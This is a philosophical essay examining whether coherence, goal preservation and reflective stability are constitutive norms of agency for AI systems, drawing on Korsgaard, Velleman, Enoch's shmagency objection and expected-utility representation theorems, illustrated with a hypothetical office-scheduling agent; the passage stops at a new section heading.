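# Coherence, Goal Preservation and Reflective Stability as Constitutive Norms for AI Agents

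## What it would mean for a rule to be part of being an agent

Constitutivism is the view that some norms have authority over agents because they follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, and a norm is a standard that an agent can meet or fail to meet. Most constitutivists hope to explain why people ought to be rational, and many also hope to explain why people ought to be moral. AI theorists have made the similar-sounding claim that a sufficiently capable AI agent, whatever its purpose, would have consistent preferences, protect its goals from change and be satisfied with its own way of making decisions. If those rules are part of being an agent, an AI system that breaks one falls short as an agent, whatever its goals, though the rules may still leave open what those goals will be. Otherwise, the rules are at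 most good advice for systems with certain goals.

### Houses and chess

Christine Korsgaard, probably the best-known constitutivist, explains the idea with a house. *Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein, 2016) sets out her reasoning as a series of questions. If someone asks why a house should have a roof, we can answer that the roof helps make it a habitable shelter. If they then ask why it should be a habitable shelter, we can only answer that sheltering people is what houses do, and someone who keeps asking has not understood what a house is. "Keep out the weather" is therefore a constitutive norm for houses, meaning a standard that applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Many other standards for houses are not constitutive. Criticizing a fluorescent purple house as ugly, for example, relies on a separate aesthetic norm, and the owner can sensibly ask why anyone should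 care about that norm.

Games involve aims as well as functions. Someone who moves chess pieces legally but makes no effort to checkmate the opponent, or even to draw, is not really playing chess. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines an activity as constitutively aiming at a goal if every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and if aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. Katsafanas argues that people who play to lose are playing a more complex version of chess, in which a further aim overrides the usual one. This reply is a little convenient, since a defender could use it against almost any counterexample, but it shows that the definition concerns an activity's structure, not how people ordinarily describe it.

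Deriving a reason from an aim requires one more premise, which Katsafanas calls Success: if something aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for it and generates reasons for action. A chess player aims at checkmate, so if moving the rook would bring checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it. If action in general has a constitutive aim, then every agent likewise has certain reasons, regardless of what it wants.

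Constitutivists want to derive norms that hold for every agent from nothing more than a description of what agents are. This would be valuable because the usual alternatives both have problems. Someone who says there are basic facts about what agents ought to do must explain what those facts are and why they have any authority over us. If norms are instead based on each person's desires, they don't apply to anyone who lacks the relevant desire.

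### Korsgaard's route and Velleman's

Korsgaard starts from the idea that an action belongs to the agent as a whole, not to some force inside the agent. Someone who wants both to go for a walk and to keep working has to choose between the two desires on some principle, and that principle determines how unified the person is. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, concludes that a good action is one that the agent chooses in a way that unifies her. On Katsafanas's reconstruction, the decisive premise is that only Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that you could will as universal laws) fully unifies an agent, so anyone who acts at all is already committed to it. Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, traces the hypothetical imperative, "take the means to your ends", to agents' efficacy and the categorical imperative to their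 autonomy. The most doubtful step is the one from unity to morality. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, points out that people with evil ends often plan with great care and may be well unified.

David Velleman starts from the smaller observation that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to watch themselves, as someone walking to the office knows where she is going. He explains this by proposing that agents want to know what they are doing, and that they satisfy this desire by forming expectations about their next action and then acting as expected. A person who would like some coffee can make sense of fetching a cup but not of pouring the pot down the sink, so her desire for self-understanding inclines her to fetch the cup. If a desire like this helps to cause every action, then self-understanding is the constitutive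 aim of action, and by Success every agent has some reason to do what would be intelligible to it. This conclusion falls well short of establishing that every agent has reason to be moral. It also rests on a hypothesis about human psychology, and an AI system's ability to get things done is not enough to show that it has the same motive.

### Thin and thick norms

The two theories differ in how much they try to derive from agency. A thin norm, such as "take the means to your ends", concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and doesn't require it to want anything in particular. A thick norm requires an agent to want or respect something in particular, such as other agents' freedom. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, someone may save money in order to travel, and travel simply because she loves it. Given that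 she loves travel, thin norms govern her saving. A thick norm would require her to adopt a new final goal or give one up.

A norm's wording can mislead readers about which kind it is. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, describes both of her imperatives as formal because they name no act and only tell agents how to derive specific imperatives from their situations and desires. But she also expects the categorical imperative to yield definite duties, such as making only promises one intends to keep. If that derivation works, a rule that names no act can still impose substantive duties.

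Korsgaard goes further and denies that the thin norm could survive alone. In an earlier essay, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she argues that unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends. If she is right, a constitutivism for AI that stopped at formal rules would be unstable, because those rules would have no authority without a thick norm behind them. Sharon Street, whose view Katsafanas also discusses, holds nearly the reverse. For Street, we justify our values by appeal to other values of ours, nothing lies underneath the whole set, and coherence is the only standard that comes with having a practical point of view. (Her coherence is a matter of values supporting one another, which is looser than the mathematical kind below.)

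Some constitutivists claim to derive substantive conclusions from modest premises. In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) starts from a Humean picture on which actions come from beliefs and desires, and adds a principle of instrumental rationality. He then considers what idealised agents would desire, and argues that everyone has reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents. An argument of this kind needs a further step before it applies to an actual machine, which may be far from the ideal.

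### Three candidates from AI theory

AI theorists have discussed three rules that could be constitutive norms, and all of them look thin:

- Coherence: an agent should have preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, which among other things rule out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Goal preservation: an agent should keep its present final goals when it could change them.
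- Reflective stability: an agent should have goals and a way of deciding that it would choose to keep after examining them.

AI researchers took the idea of coherence from economics and decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the axioms in the 1940s, and AI textbooks adopted expected utility maximisation as their model of a rational agent. Goal preservation became a topic in AI safety through Steve Omohundro, around 2008, and Nick Bostrom, around 2012, who argued that agents with very different goals would all tend to protect those goals. Reflective stability came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted to know what a system able to rewrite its own code would do to its decision procedure.

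Imagine an agent that schedules meetings for an office, which helps to distinguish coherence, goal preservation and reflective stability. Its objective is to minimise idle hours, the time staff lose in gaps between meetings, and the agent can edit the file that stores this objective. It expects its schedules to leave 30 idle hours a week under the current objective, and 45 if it replaced that objective with "hold as many meetings as possible". The edit would add 15 idle hours a week, which is worse by the agent's current objective, so it leaves the file alone and its goal is preserved.

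Suppose the agent also settles each request as it arrives, and works out that planning the whole week at once would bring the figure down to 20 hours. It would then choose to replace its own method, so it is not reflectively stable, although its goal has not changed. Finally, if it compares time slots two at a time using a flawed shortcut, and ends up preferring Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Monday for the staff meeting, it is not coherent either.

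### Four tests

A rule passes the scope test if it applies to a system simply because the system is an agent. "Book nothing before nine" fails, since it applies to the scheduling agent only because the office wrote it in, and a chess program is under no such rule. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because playing chess or doing anything else of the kind is already acting. But Ferrero has in mind agents that respond to reasons and can ask for and give them, and software that drives down a count of idle hours may not be an agent in that sense. This makes it difficult to apply constitutivism to AI, because a richer account of agency might support more norms but covers fewer machines. Many systems also cannot edit their objectives, so a norm of goal preservation covers all agents only in the conditional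 form "if you can change your final goals, keep them."

The error test is whether an agent can break the rule and remain an agent. A constitutive norm has to pass, since otherwise nobody could violate it. Peter Railton uses metals as a comparison, which Kathryn Lindeman takes up in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*. A sample with atomic number 82 is not defective gold, because it is not gold. Silverstein thinks that Korsgaard's theory fails this test. If giving shelter is what makes something a house, then a structure that shelters nobody is not a house, and by the same reasoning behaviour that does not unify an agent is not an action. Korsgaard answers that being an action comes in degrees. Silverstein seems right to reply that the worse an action is, the less of an action it is, and so the less the standard applies to it.

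Velleman's version avoids the trouble because behavior counts as action if it aims at self-understanding, and only good action has to achieve it. Pauer-Studer offers another approach, again using chess. A player who moves a pawn crosswise once has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, her opponent will conclude that she is no longer playing chess. The scheduling agent's cyclic preferences over three weekdays look like the single bad move, because the agent still books rooms and reacts to new information. If its preferences reversed at every comparison, however, nobody could say what it was trying to do, and there would be little point in calling it an agent. It is unclear how much incoherence it would take to reach that point.

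A rule that passes the scope and error tests may still fail the authority test, because the agent may have no reason to care about it. Silverstein's example is a knife made of cotton. It is a terrible knife, but that alone gives nobody, not even a knife-maker, a reason to use steel unless somebody needs to cut something. Constitutivists need to explain why being a defective agent would be any different. David Enoch raises this challenge with the "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the features from which constitutivists derive norms. Silverstein finds a similar gap in Velleman's theory, because the constitutive aim is only a fact about which motives produce behaviour. He thinks constitutivists need a separate account of what reasons are to close that gap.

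If the scheduling agent's cyclic preferences make it move the staff meeting round and round, and each move opens new gaps in people's days, then it has a reason to get rid of the cycle because its objective is to reduce idle hours. But a system that lost nothing by its cycle would not have this reason, so the reason does not show that avoiding cycles is part of being an agent. A rule can be useful to almost every agent, and so be a good basis for predicting what AI systems will do, without being constitutive of agency.

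Reflective stability faces a version of the same problem. Ferrero argues that agency is closed under reflection, meaning that an agent that asks whether to remain an agent is still exercising its agency. He adds that closure does not guarantee stability, because the agent might decide to stop being one. So although the scheduling agent must use some method of deciding while it reviews its methods, that gives it no reason to keep the one it has.

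The content test is whether the rule excludes any final goal, and it matters most for what constitutivism could tell us about AI. If the scheduling agent's objective were reversed, so that it tried to waste as many staff hours as possible, it could still rank every schedule consistently, refuse to edit the file and approve of its decision method on inspection. A thick norm of respect for other people's time would exclude that goal, but none of the three formal rules obviously does. The answer is less clear for some stranger goals. Suppose the goal in the file is for the file's whole contents to be different every Monday. The agent can satisfy that goal on the first Monday only by overwriting it, so a strict rule of goal preservation would forbid the agent from pursuing it, even though the rule doesn't specify what the agent should want.

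## Philosophical arguments that an agent must be coherent

Philosophers have argued in two ways that coherence is part of being an agent. In work on interpretation, mainly from the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we can ascribe beliefs and preferences only to something whose attitudes largely fit together, so a thoroughly incoherent creature would have no preferences at all. Christine Korsgaard argues from the nature of willing that someone who never takes the means to an end does not will that end. Both arguments make a good case that agents need some coherence, but much less than expected-utility theory requires.

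### Making sense of a stranger

Lewis imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man, and asked how those facts settle what he believes and wants. His movements at any one moment are not enough. If he fills a glass at the tap and drinks, he may want water and believe that the tap supplies it, but he may also want to die and believe that the tap supplies poison. To choose between such pairs, an interpreter has to look at the rest of his behaviour and ascribe the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of all of it. Davidson took a similar view of everything we ascribe to people, including what they mean by their words. The argument runs roughly as follows:

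1. Having a preference is not an isolated fact about a creature. A preference exists only as part of a pattern of beliefs, desires and actions that makes sense of what the creature does.
2. A pattern makes sense of behaviour only if most of its parts support one another.
3. So a creature whose attitudes mostly failed to fit together would not have preferences.

Davidson compared preference with length. If one rod were longer than a second, the second longer than a third and the third longer than the first, we could not give the rods lengths in metres, and it would be unclear what "longer" meant. He thought cyclic preferences were similarly hard to make sense of, and doubted that we could say what would convince us that someone held them all at once rather than having changed his mind.

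The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is a claim about what preferences are and not only about how we discover them. AI researchers often take a version of it from Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets this to mean that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only facts about how well we can model it as one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. If usefulness is only evidence, an incoherent system could have preferences that we cannot easily detect, and the first premise would be false.

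Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, finds the same division in work on AI agency. Instrumentalists hold that to have goals is to behave in a certain pattern, so anything with goals by their standard is already fairly coherent. Realists hold that goals are real internal representations, and a system could have each of these independently of the others. The scheduling agent from the previous section, for example, might have one component that represents short gaps as a goal and another that represents long lunch breaks as a goal, with nothing to weigh the two against each other. On a realist view, it would have both goals and still be incoherent. Shea concludes that realists should add coherence as a separate requirement for agency.

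### Going round in a circle

How incoherent would a system have to be before it stopped having preferences? Suppose the scheduling agent can hold the staff meeting on one of three days, A, B or C. In each trial we offer it A or B, then B or C, then C or A. In 5% of trials it chooses in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A), and in the rest it follows the ranking A, B, C. We then raise the share of circular trials to 95%. The table shows how many of its individual choices an observer would predict correctly under each of three assumptions.

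| Circular trials | It follows the ranking A, B, C | It follows the next most accurate ranking | It always goes round the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 98.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 98.3% |

When 5% of trials are circular, the agent is easy to interpret. It prefers A to B and B to C, and occasionally slips when choosing between A and C. At 95%, the same ranking still predicts about two choices in three, which is better than guessing, but the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B do almost as well. The agent's behaviour then gives us hardly any grounds for ascribing one ranking instead of another, and Davidson and Lewis would presumably say that it has more or less lost any overall preference among the days. The loss is gradual, with no abrupt change in the agent even at 50%, above which the circle becomes the better prediction.

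The agent's cyclic choices are still much easier to predict than random ones. An observer who expects the cycle will correctly predict about 98% of the agent's choices, whereas nobody can expect to predict more than half the choices of a system that flips a fair coin each time.

A defender of the interpretive argument can reply that regular behavior is not enough to show preferences, since a compass needle behaves regularly and has none. We also need to see what the agent finds attractive in its choices. But we could do that by describing the options more finely. Perhaps the agent chooses "C when the alternative was A", which it values for some reason that doesn't arise when the alternative is B. If we may divide options as finely as we like, we can fit a ranking to any choices, and the requirement of coherence excludes nothing. Interpreters therefore have to limit which differences between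 options can matter to an agent, and consistency alone doesn't tell them where to set the limit.

The choice of test matters even if the agent chooses C over A only 5% of the time. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) contrasts Dennett's test, whether the intentional stance improves our predictions, with a test of whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. An occasional slip hardly matters under Dennett's test, but under a strict consistency test a single choice of C over A rules out the hypothesis that the agent prefers A to C and always acts on its preferences.

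### Willing and wishing

Korsgaard's argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* does not depend on an observer. She first rejects two other explanations of the instrumental principle, which says that we should take the means to our ends. On the empiricist view, usually credited to Hume, my end is what I most want, and my actions show what that is. I can then never fail to pursue my ends, so the principle never requires me to act differently. On the rationalist view, the principle is a truth that I recognise and then apply to my own case. But if someone needed a principle to get from her ends to the means, she would presumably need another to get from that principle to action.

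Her own explanation relies on the difference between willing something and wishing for it. Many people wish they spoke Portuguese, but someone who wills it sets out to be the cause of her speaking it. She can only be the cause by doing things that lead to it, such as going to classes and practising, so in willing the end she commits herself to taking some means. If she skips a class because she is tired, she falls short of a commitment that she still has. But if tiredness, boredom or a film stops her every time, and she never even opens a book, she is no different from someone who merely wishes she spoke Portuguese.

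Wallace (2001) points out in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that there is no real requirement to take the means to an end one merely desires, so the principle is narrower than it first appears. It is hard to say what would separate desire from commitment in software. The scheduling agent acts on an objective stored in a file, but we cannot tell from the file whether the agent is committed to the objective or has something more like a persistent urge.

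The circular agent passes Korsgaard's test as long as nobody keeps offering it alternatives. Whenever it settles on a day, it books a room and sends out the invitations, so it takes the means to each end while it has that end. If somebody does keep offering alternatives, it drops A for C, C for B and B for A, and the meeting never takes place, much like the student who never opens a book. At 5% this would rarely happen, while at 95% it would happen almost every time somebody went through the offers. But even the 95% agent holds its meeting if the offers stop. Korsgaard gives us a reason to accept a rule about pursuing the ends one has settled on, but not a rule about how preferences among three options must line up, still less the rest of the axioms.

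### Room for mistakes

Both arguments have trouble with the error test, which requires that a rule be possible to break if it is to guide anyone. Douglas Lavin (2004) calls this requirement the error constraint. If an incoherent creature has no preferences, it has no incoherent preferences, so it has not broken any rule about them. Similarly, if skipping classes shows that the student never willed to learn Portuguese, she hasn't failed to take the means to an end she wills. Leffler notes in *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024) that critics have often presented this as the main problem for constitutivism about rationality.

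Constitutivists can answer as Velleman does, by separating what it takes to be an agent from what it takes to be a good one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) describes several theories with this structure. On James Dreier's theory, for example, an agent is disposed to deliberate by the rule of taking the means to what it desires. The disposition makes it an agent, and the rule is the standard for how well it exercises its agency on a given occasion. An agent can have the disposition without always following the rule, so it can make mistakes and still be an agent.

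Others treat agency as a matter of degree. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), an AI system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and that it adapts robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Under either approach, the 5% agent is an agent that makes mistakes. The 95% agent is harder to classify, because three weekdays are a small part of its work. If it handles rooms, travel and holidays sensibly, its attitudes still largely fit together, and Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny that it is an agent, despite its one very odd habit.

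This leaves room for error, but it gives up the simplest route to expected-utility coherence. On this view, every agent must be coherent enough to count as an agent, but need not be fully coherent. The threshold doesn't establish that full coherence is the standard by which to judge agents, though a constitutivist may still hold that it is. Similarly, a table has to be fairly flat or things will roll off it, but grinding it to the precision of a telescope mirror wouldn't make it a better table. We would need a further argument that each additional bit of coherence makes an agent better as an agent.

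Shea supports a looser standard. He uses "coherence" to mean that an agent should not act in ways that undermine its own goals. Someone who wants both food and her friends' respect has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or she will make sacrifices for one goal and then undo the gains in pursuit of the other. Shea thinks that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people, and that one way systems become more like agents is by having more sophisticated mechanisms to limit it. He also argues that a system needs these mechanisms more as its ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, because its actions are then more likely to undermine one another. So a more capable AI agent may need better mechanisms just to stay as coherent as a simple one. Shea's standard requires agents to trade off their goals stably enough to achieve them, and a system could do this while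 violating the axioms in plenty of cases that never come up.

### Why be an agent?

Enoch's shmagency objection (2006) is that even if someone showed that full coherence is a constitutive standard of agency, we could still ask why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains the objection using chess. If the building is about to collapse, a player should leave rather than advance her rook, even if that is the correct move. The correct move matters to her only if she has some reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, and for the sake of argument he accepts whatever account of agency the constitutivist prefers. He concludes that constitutivists can establish only conditional claims, such as "if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to be coherent", and cannot show that the condition holds.

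Ferrero replies that agency is closed under reflection, meaning that agents who wonder whether to remain agents answer by the standards of agency. Ferrero also holds that asking for practical reasons is itself an exercise of agency, so the external question cannot arise, since only a being that was not an agent could ask it. Enoch answered in 2011 by imagining a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. There is something incoherent about her writing it, but her argument might still be sound. Paakkunainen agrees with Enoch and adds that a shmagent might be good at theoretical reasoning without ever acting, and could wonder out of curiosity whether agents have any reason to be agents.

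Enoch also objects that "you should do this" does not follow from "you inescapably do this". Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, defends Ferrero because Ferrero's kind of inescapability is meant only to block the external question. Constitutivists can look elsewhere for the source of the norms' authority. That is a fair defence, but it means that inescapability alone gives an agent no reason to be coherent.

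Silverstein denies that agency is inescapable. People escape it every night by falling asleep. Having to act to leave agency deliberately doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something in an office to leave it doesn't make the office a prison. The norms of agency may even recommend giving it up, as when someone jumps on a grenade to save her comrades. Silverstein's own reply is that only beings capable of acting for reasons have reasons for action. If squirrels don't act for reasons, it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have, and on his view the same goes for shmagents. He accepts that some philosophers would say squirrels do act for reasons, but that is a disagreement about what agency is, and Enoch had promised not to rely on such a disagreement.

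Paakkunainen's reply is simpler, and it seems to me the best of the three. She argues that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. An object is red because of how its surface reflects light, but those surface properties don't have to be red themselves. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why agents have reasons even if there is no earlier reason to be an agent. She says that this only removes an objection. Constitutivists, including those who defend coherence, still have to show that their standards pass the authority test, which the standards of chess fail for anyone who would rather use the pieces for something else.

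### Rational except on Tuesdays

Leffler argues in his 2024 paper that shmagency comes back as a problem for thin norms, which he calls norms of structural rationality. He grants that existing agents may be unable to escape agency by reasoning, but there could still be beings who were never agents in the constitutivist's sense. He imagines creatures who follow every change of fashion and are invested in nothing. They have no commitment to taking the means to their ends, but they do so often enough to survive because their desires happen to draw their attention to the means. Leffler stipulates that they are intelligent and can deliberate, and he thinks norms of rationality should apply to them as they apply to us. A constitutivist who derives those norms from a commitment the creatures lack can't explain why the norms apply to them. Leffler thinks that offering a separate explanation for each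 kind of mind would be ad hoc and disunified.

Leffler's other argument is against constitutivists who defend the norms by saying that agency is valuable. A creature that followed the rule "take the means to your ends, except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays" would be almost indistinguishable from a rational agent, and whatever good comes of following the ordinary rule would come of following this one too. The rule with the exception would even be better in some circumstances, such as when a demon punished everyone who followed the ordinary rule. Leffler uses the same reasoning against Michael Smith's view that to be good as an agent is to be fully coherent. Of the views he discusses, Smith's is perhaps the closest to the claim about expected utility.

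The demon example is the weaker part of this argument. A threat can give me a reason to make myself irrational, just as a bribe can give a chess player a reason to lose, but the bribe does not turn her blunder into a good move. Leffler considers a similar reply and doubts that being tormented forever could be a good way to be an agent. He seems to me to confuse what is good for an agent with what makes it good as an agent. The Tuesday rule is a harder problem because it does not depend on a demon. If being an agent requires only enough coherence, a creature that follows the Tuesday rule has enough, and we need a reason to judge it by the ordinary rule rather than its own.

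Leffler suggests that constitutivists might give up the assumption that norms of rationality bind every possible agent and near-agent. The norms could still bind the vast majority of humans. That may be enough for moral philosophy, but not for AI, where coherence was interesting because it was supposed to hold for machines very different from us.

### Deciding whether to build one

Ferrero's reply from inescapability concerns someone who is already an agent and asks whether to be one. An engineer who asks whether to build an agent is exercising her own agency, but her question is about a system that doesn't exist yet, and deciding against it is not self-defeating. As with whether to play chess, the answer depends on what she wants. An office might be better off with a plain calendar that does nothing until somebody types in a meeting. So Ferrero's reply does not carry over to the decision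 to build an agent. At most it applies to the system afterwards, if the system can reflect on its own agency. Silverstein's and Paakkunainen's replies carry over better, because on their views a system that is an agent has its reasons whether or not anyone had a good reason to build it.

But the engineer can also build something that is nearly an agent, and in such cases Leffler's examples are not far-fetched. Suppose that the operators make the scheduling agent ignore all its plans during a maintenance hour at 2 a.m. every Tuesday, even when it predicts that a room booking will lapse as a result. The agent follows something very close to Leffler's rule, and the operators have a good reason for the exception. If a philosopher told them that their product was therefore a shmagent, they would have no reason to change it. Calling the agent fully coherent, on the grounds that ignoring its plans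 at that hour is one of its goals, is the kind of redescription that makes any behaviour coherent.

Shea concludes that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them the capacity for consistency and unity of purpose, through either architecture or training. This requirement applies to people who have already decided that they want an agent, and it leaves open how much coherence they should aim for. For example, an agent that only books meetings for an office may need far less coherence than the axioms require.

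## What the expected-utility theorems prove, and what they leave open

The arguments from interpretation and willing support only a loose standard of coherence, so someone who thinks that every agent should satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory needs another argument. AI theorists often cite representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. But the theorems apply only to agents that already satisfy the axioms, and how much the axioms rule out depends on what we count as an outcome.

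### Four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery gives each of a finite list of outcomes some probability, for example a 70% chance that the staff meeting takes place on Monday and a 30% chance that it doesn't take place at all. An agent "weakly prefers" lottery L to lottery M if it prefers L or is indifferent between them. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M or weakly prefers M to L.
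- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: take any third lottery N and any probability p above zero. The agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if it weakly prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N".

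If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, then there is a function u that assigns a real number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function u is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that we can replace it only with a function of the form au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expectation of such a function satisfies all four axioms.

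To see where the numbers come from, suppose the scheduling agent distinguishes three outcomes for the staff meeting: full attendance, half attendance and no attendance. It prefers them in that order. We are free to choose two of the numbers, so let full attendance be 1 and no attendance 0. We offer the agent a choice between half attendance for certain and a gamble that gives full attendance with probability p and no attendance otherwise. It takes the gamble at p = 0.99 and refuses it at p = 0.01. By continuity, there is a probability in between at which it is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, the utility of half attendance is 0.7.

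This one gamble determines every other choice among lotteries over the three outcomes. Suppose lottery X offers a 50% chance of half attendance and lottery Y offers a 40% chance of full attendance. Both otherwise give an empty room. By independence, we can replace the half attendance in X with the gamble that the agent finds equally good, which turns X into a 35% chance of full attendance. Y offers 40%, so the agent must prefer Y. Multiplying utilities by probabilities gives the same ranking, 0.35 against 0.40.

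Starting with utilities of 120 and 20 instead of 1 and 0 would give 90 for half attendance, and 55 and 60 for the two lotteries, so the agent would make the same choices. As Yudkowsky points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a utility function multiplied by 9.2 is in effect the same function. We can therefore compare the gaps between outcomes, but we can't meaningfully say that an agent finds one outcome twice as good as another. The theorem also doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers, which fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

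### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, which works for roulette, where the odds are known, but not for events such as a train strike. Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954, building on work by Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* notes. Savage treats an act as a function from possible states of the world to consequences, and the agent has preferences among acts. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a single probability function over states, and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Suppose the agent would rather win a prize if there is a strike than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. We can infer that it considers a strike more likely than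 not, and we can find out how likely by comparing the strike with other chance events. Savage thus derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences, but he needs stronger assumptions to do so, including that the agent has preferences about acts that lead to the same consequence in every state.

### If the axioms hold

Both theorems are conditional, and neither gives an agent any reason to satisfy the axioms. Advising an agent to maximise expected utility adds nothing to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because an agent that satisfies them all already does so, and one that breaks any of them has no utility function whose expected value represents its preferences. A constitutivist therefore has to defend each axiom separately, perhaps by arguing that agents who break it can end up worse off by their own preferences.

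Each of the axioms is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the idea that expected-utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk-aversion. Someone who refuses even a tiny risk of death to gain a penny violates continuity. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, but isn't indifferent between them, violates completeness. So does someone with no view about whether a strike is more or less likely than a coin landing heads, if she therefore cannot rank a bet on one against a bet on the other. Risk-aversion can lead people to violate independence, as in the Allais example below.

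The theorems also don't show that an agent has a utility function in mind when it chooses. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who approves every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every treatment that costs more than $600,000, with no treatments in between. His choices are consistent with valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, and he may never have thought of a figure. Similarly, a utility function that fits the scheduling agent's choices describes those choices, but it need not match the objective in the agent's file.

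The theorems also don't cover agents that only come close to satisfying the axioms. A single violation means that no utility function fits all of an agent's preferences. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calls it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, which no real agent has. So the theorems don't strictly apply to any agent we are likely to meet.

We can only tell whether an agent's preferences are coherent once we know what they are preferences between. Otherwise, the axioms look like an ideal example of a thin norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this sort of theory a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

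### Passing up a sure million

The economist Allais published a counterexample to independence in the 1950s. People first choose between two gambles, P and Q, on a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and then between two others, R and S, on a separate draw.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
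| R | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| S | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose P over Q, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and S over R, because 10% and 11% are nearly the same and five million is a lot more than one. No utility function fits both choices. If we write out the expected utilities of P and Q and subtract 0.89u($1 million) from each, preferring P means that

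0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing).

If we do the same for R and S and subtract 0.89u(nothing) from each, preferring S means that

0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing) > 0.11u($1 million).

These contradict each other. The table shows why the combination violates independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under P as under Q, and the same under R as under S, so they should make no difference to either choice. Without them, P is identical to R, and Q to S.

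Someone who made these choices might reply that the table is wrong. If she chose Q and drew ticket 1, she would get nothing after passing up a sure million, and would regret it for the rest of her life. If she chose S and drew ticket 1, she would also get nothing, but she would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose we treat these as different outcomes and assign a utility of 0 to plain "nothing", 1 to $1 million, 1.2 to $5 million, and −2 to "nothing, after passing up a sure million". Then P has an expected utility of 1 and Q has 0.99, while S has 0.12 and R has 0.11. Her choices now maximise expected utility and no longer violate independence.

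Under the new description, these numbers require the regretful outcome to have a utility below −1, so the regret has to matter more to her than the difference between nothing and a million dollars. If her other gambles showed that $5 million had a utility of 2 for her, the regretful outcome would have to be below −9, which is much harder to believe. But the axioms don't rule out implausible utilities.

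Describing outcomes more finely also creates a technical problem. The theorem requires preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, so she must now be able to compare ten dollars with a gamble between $5 million and "nothing, after passing up a sure million". She could never face that choice, because it includes no sure million to pass up. The finer description therefore avoids the violation only by requiring preferences that no choice could reveal.

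### Maurice's holiday

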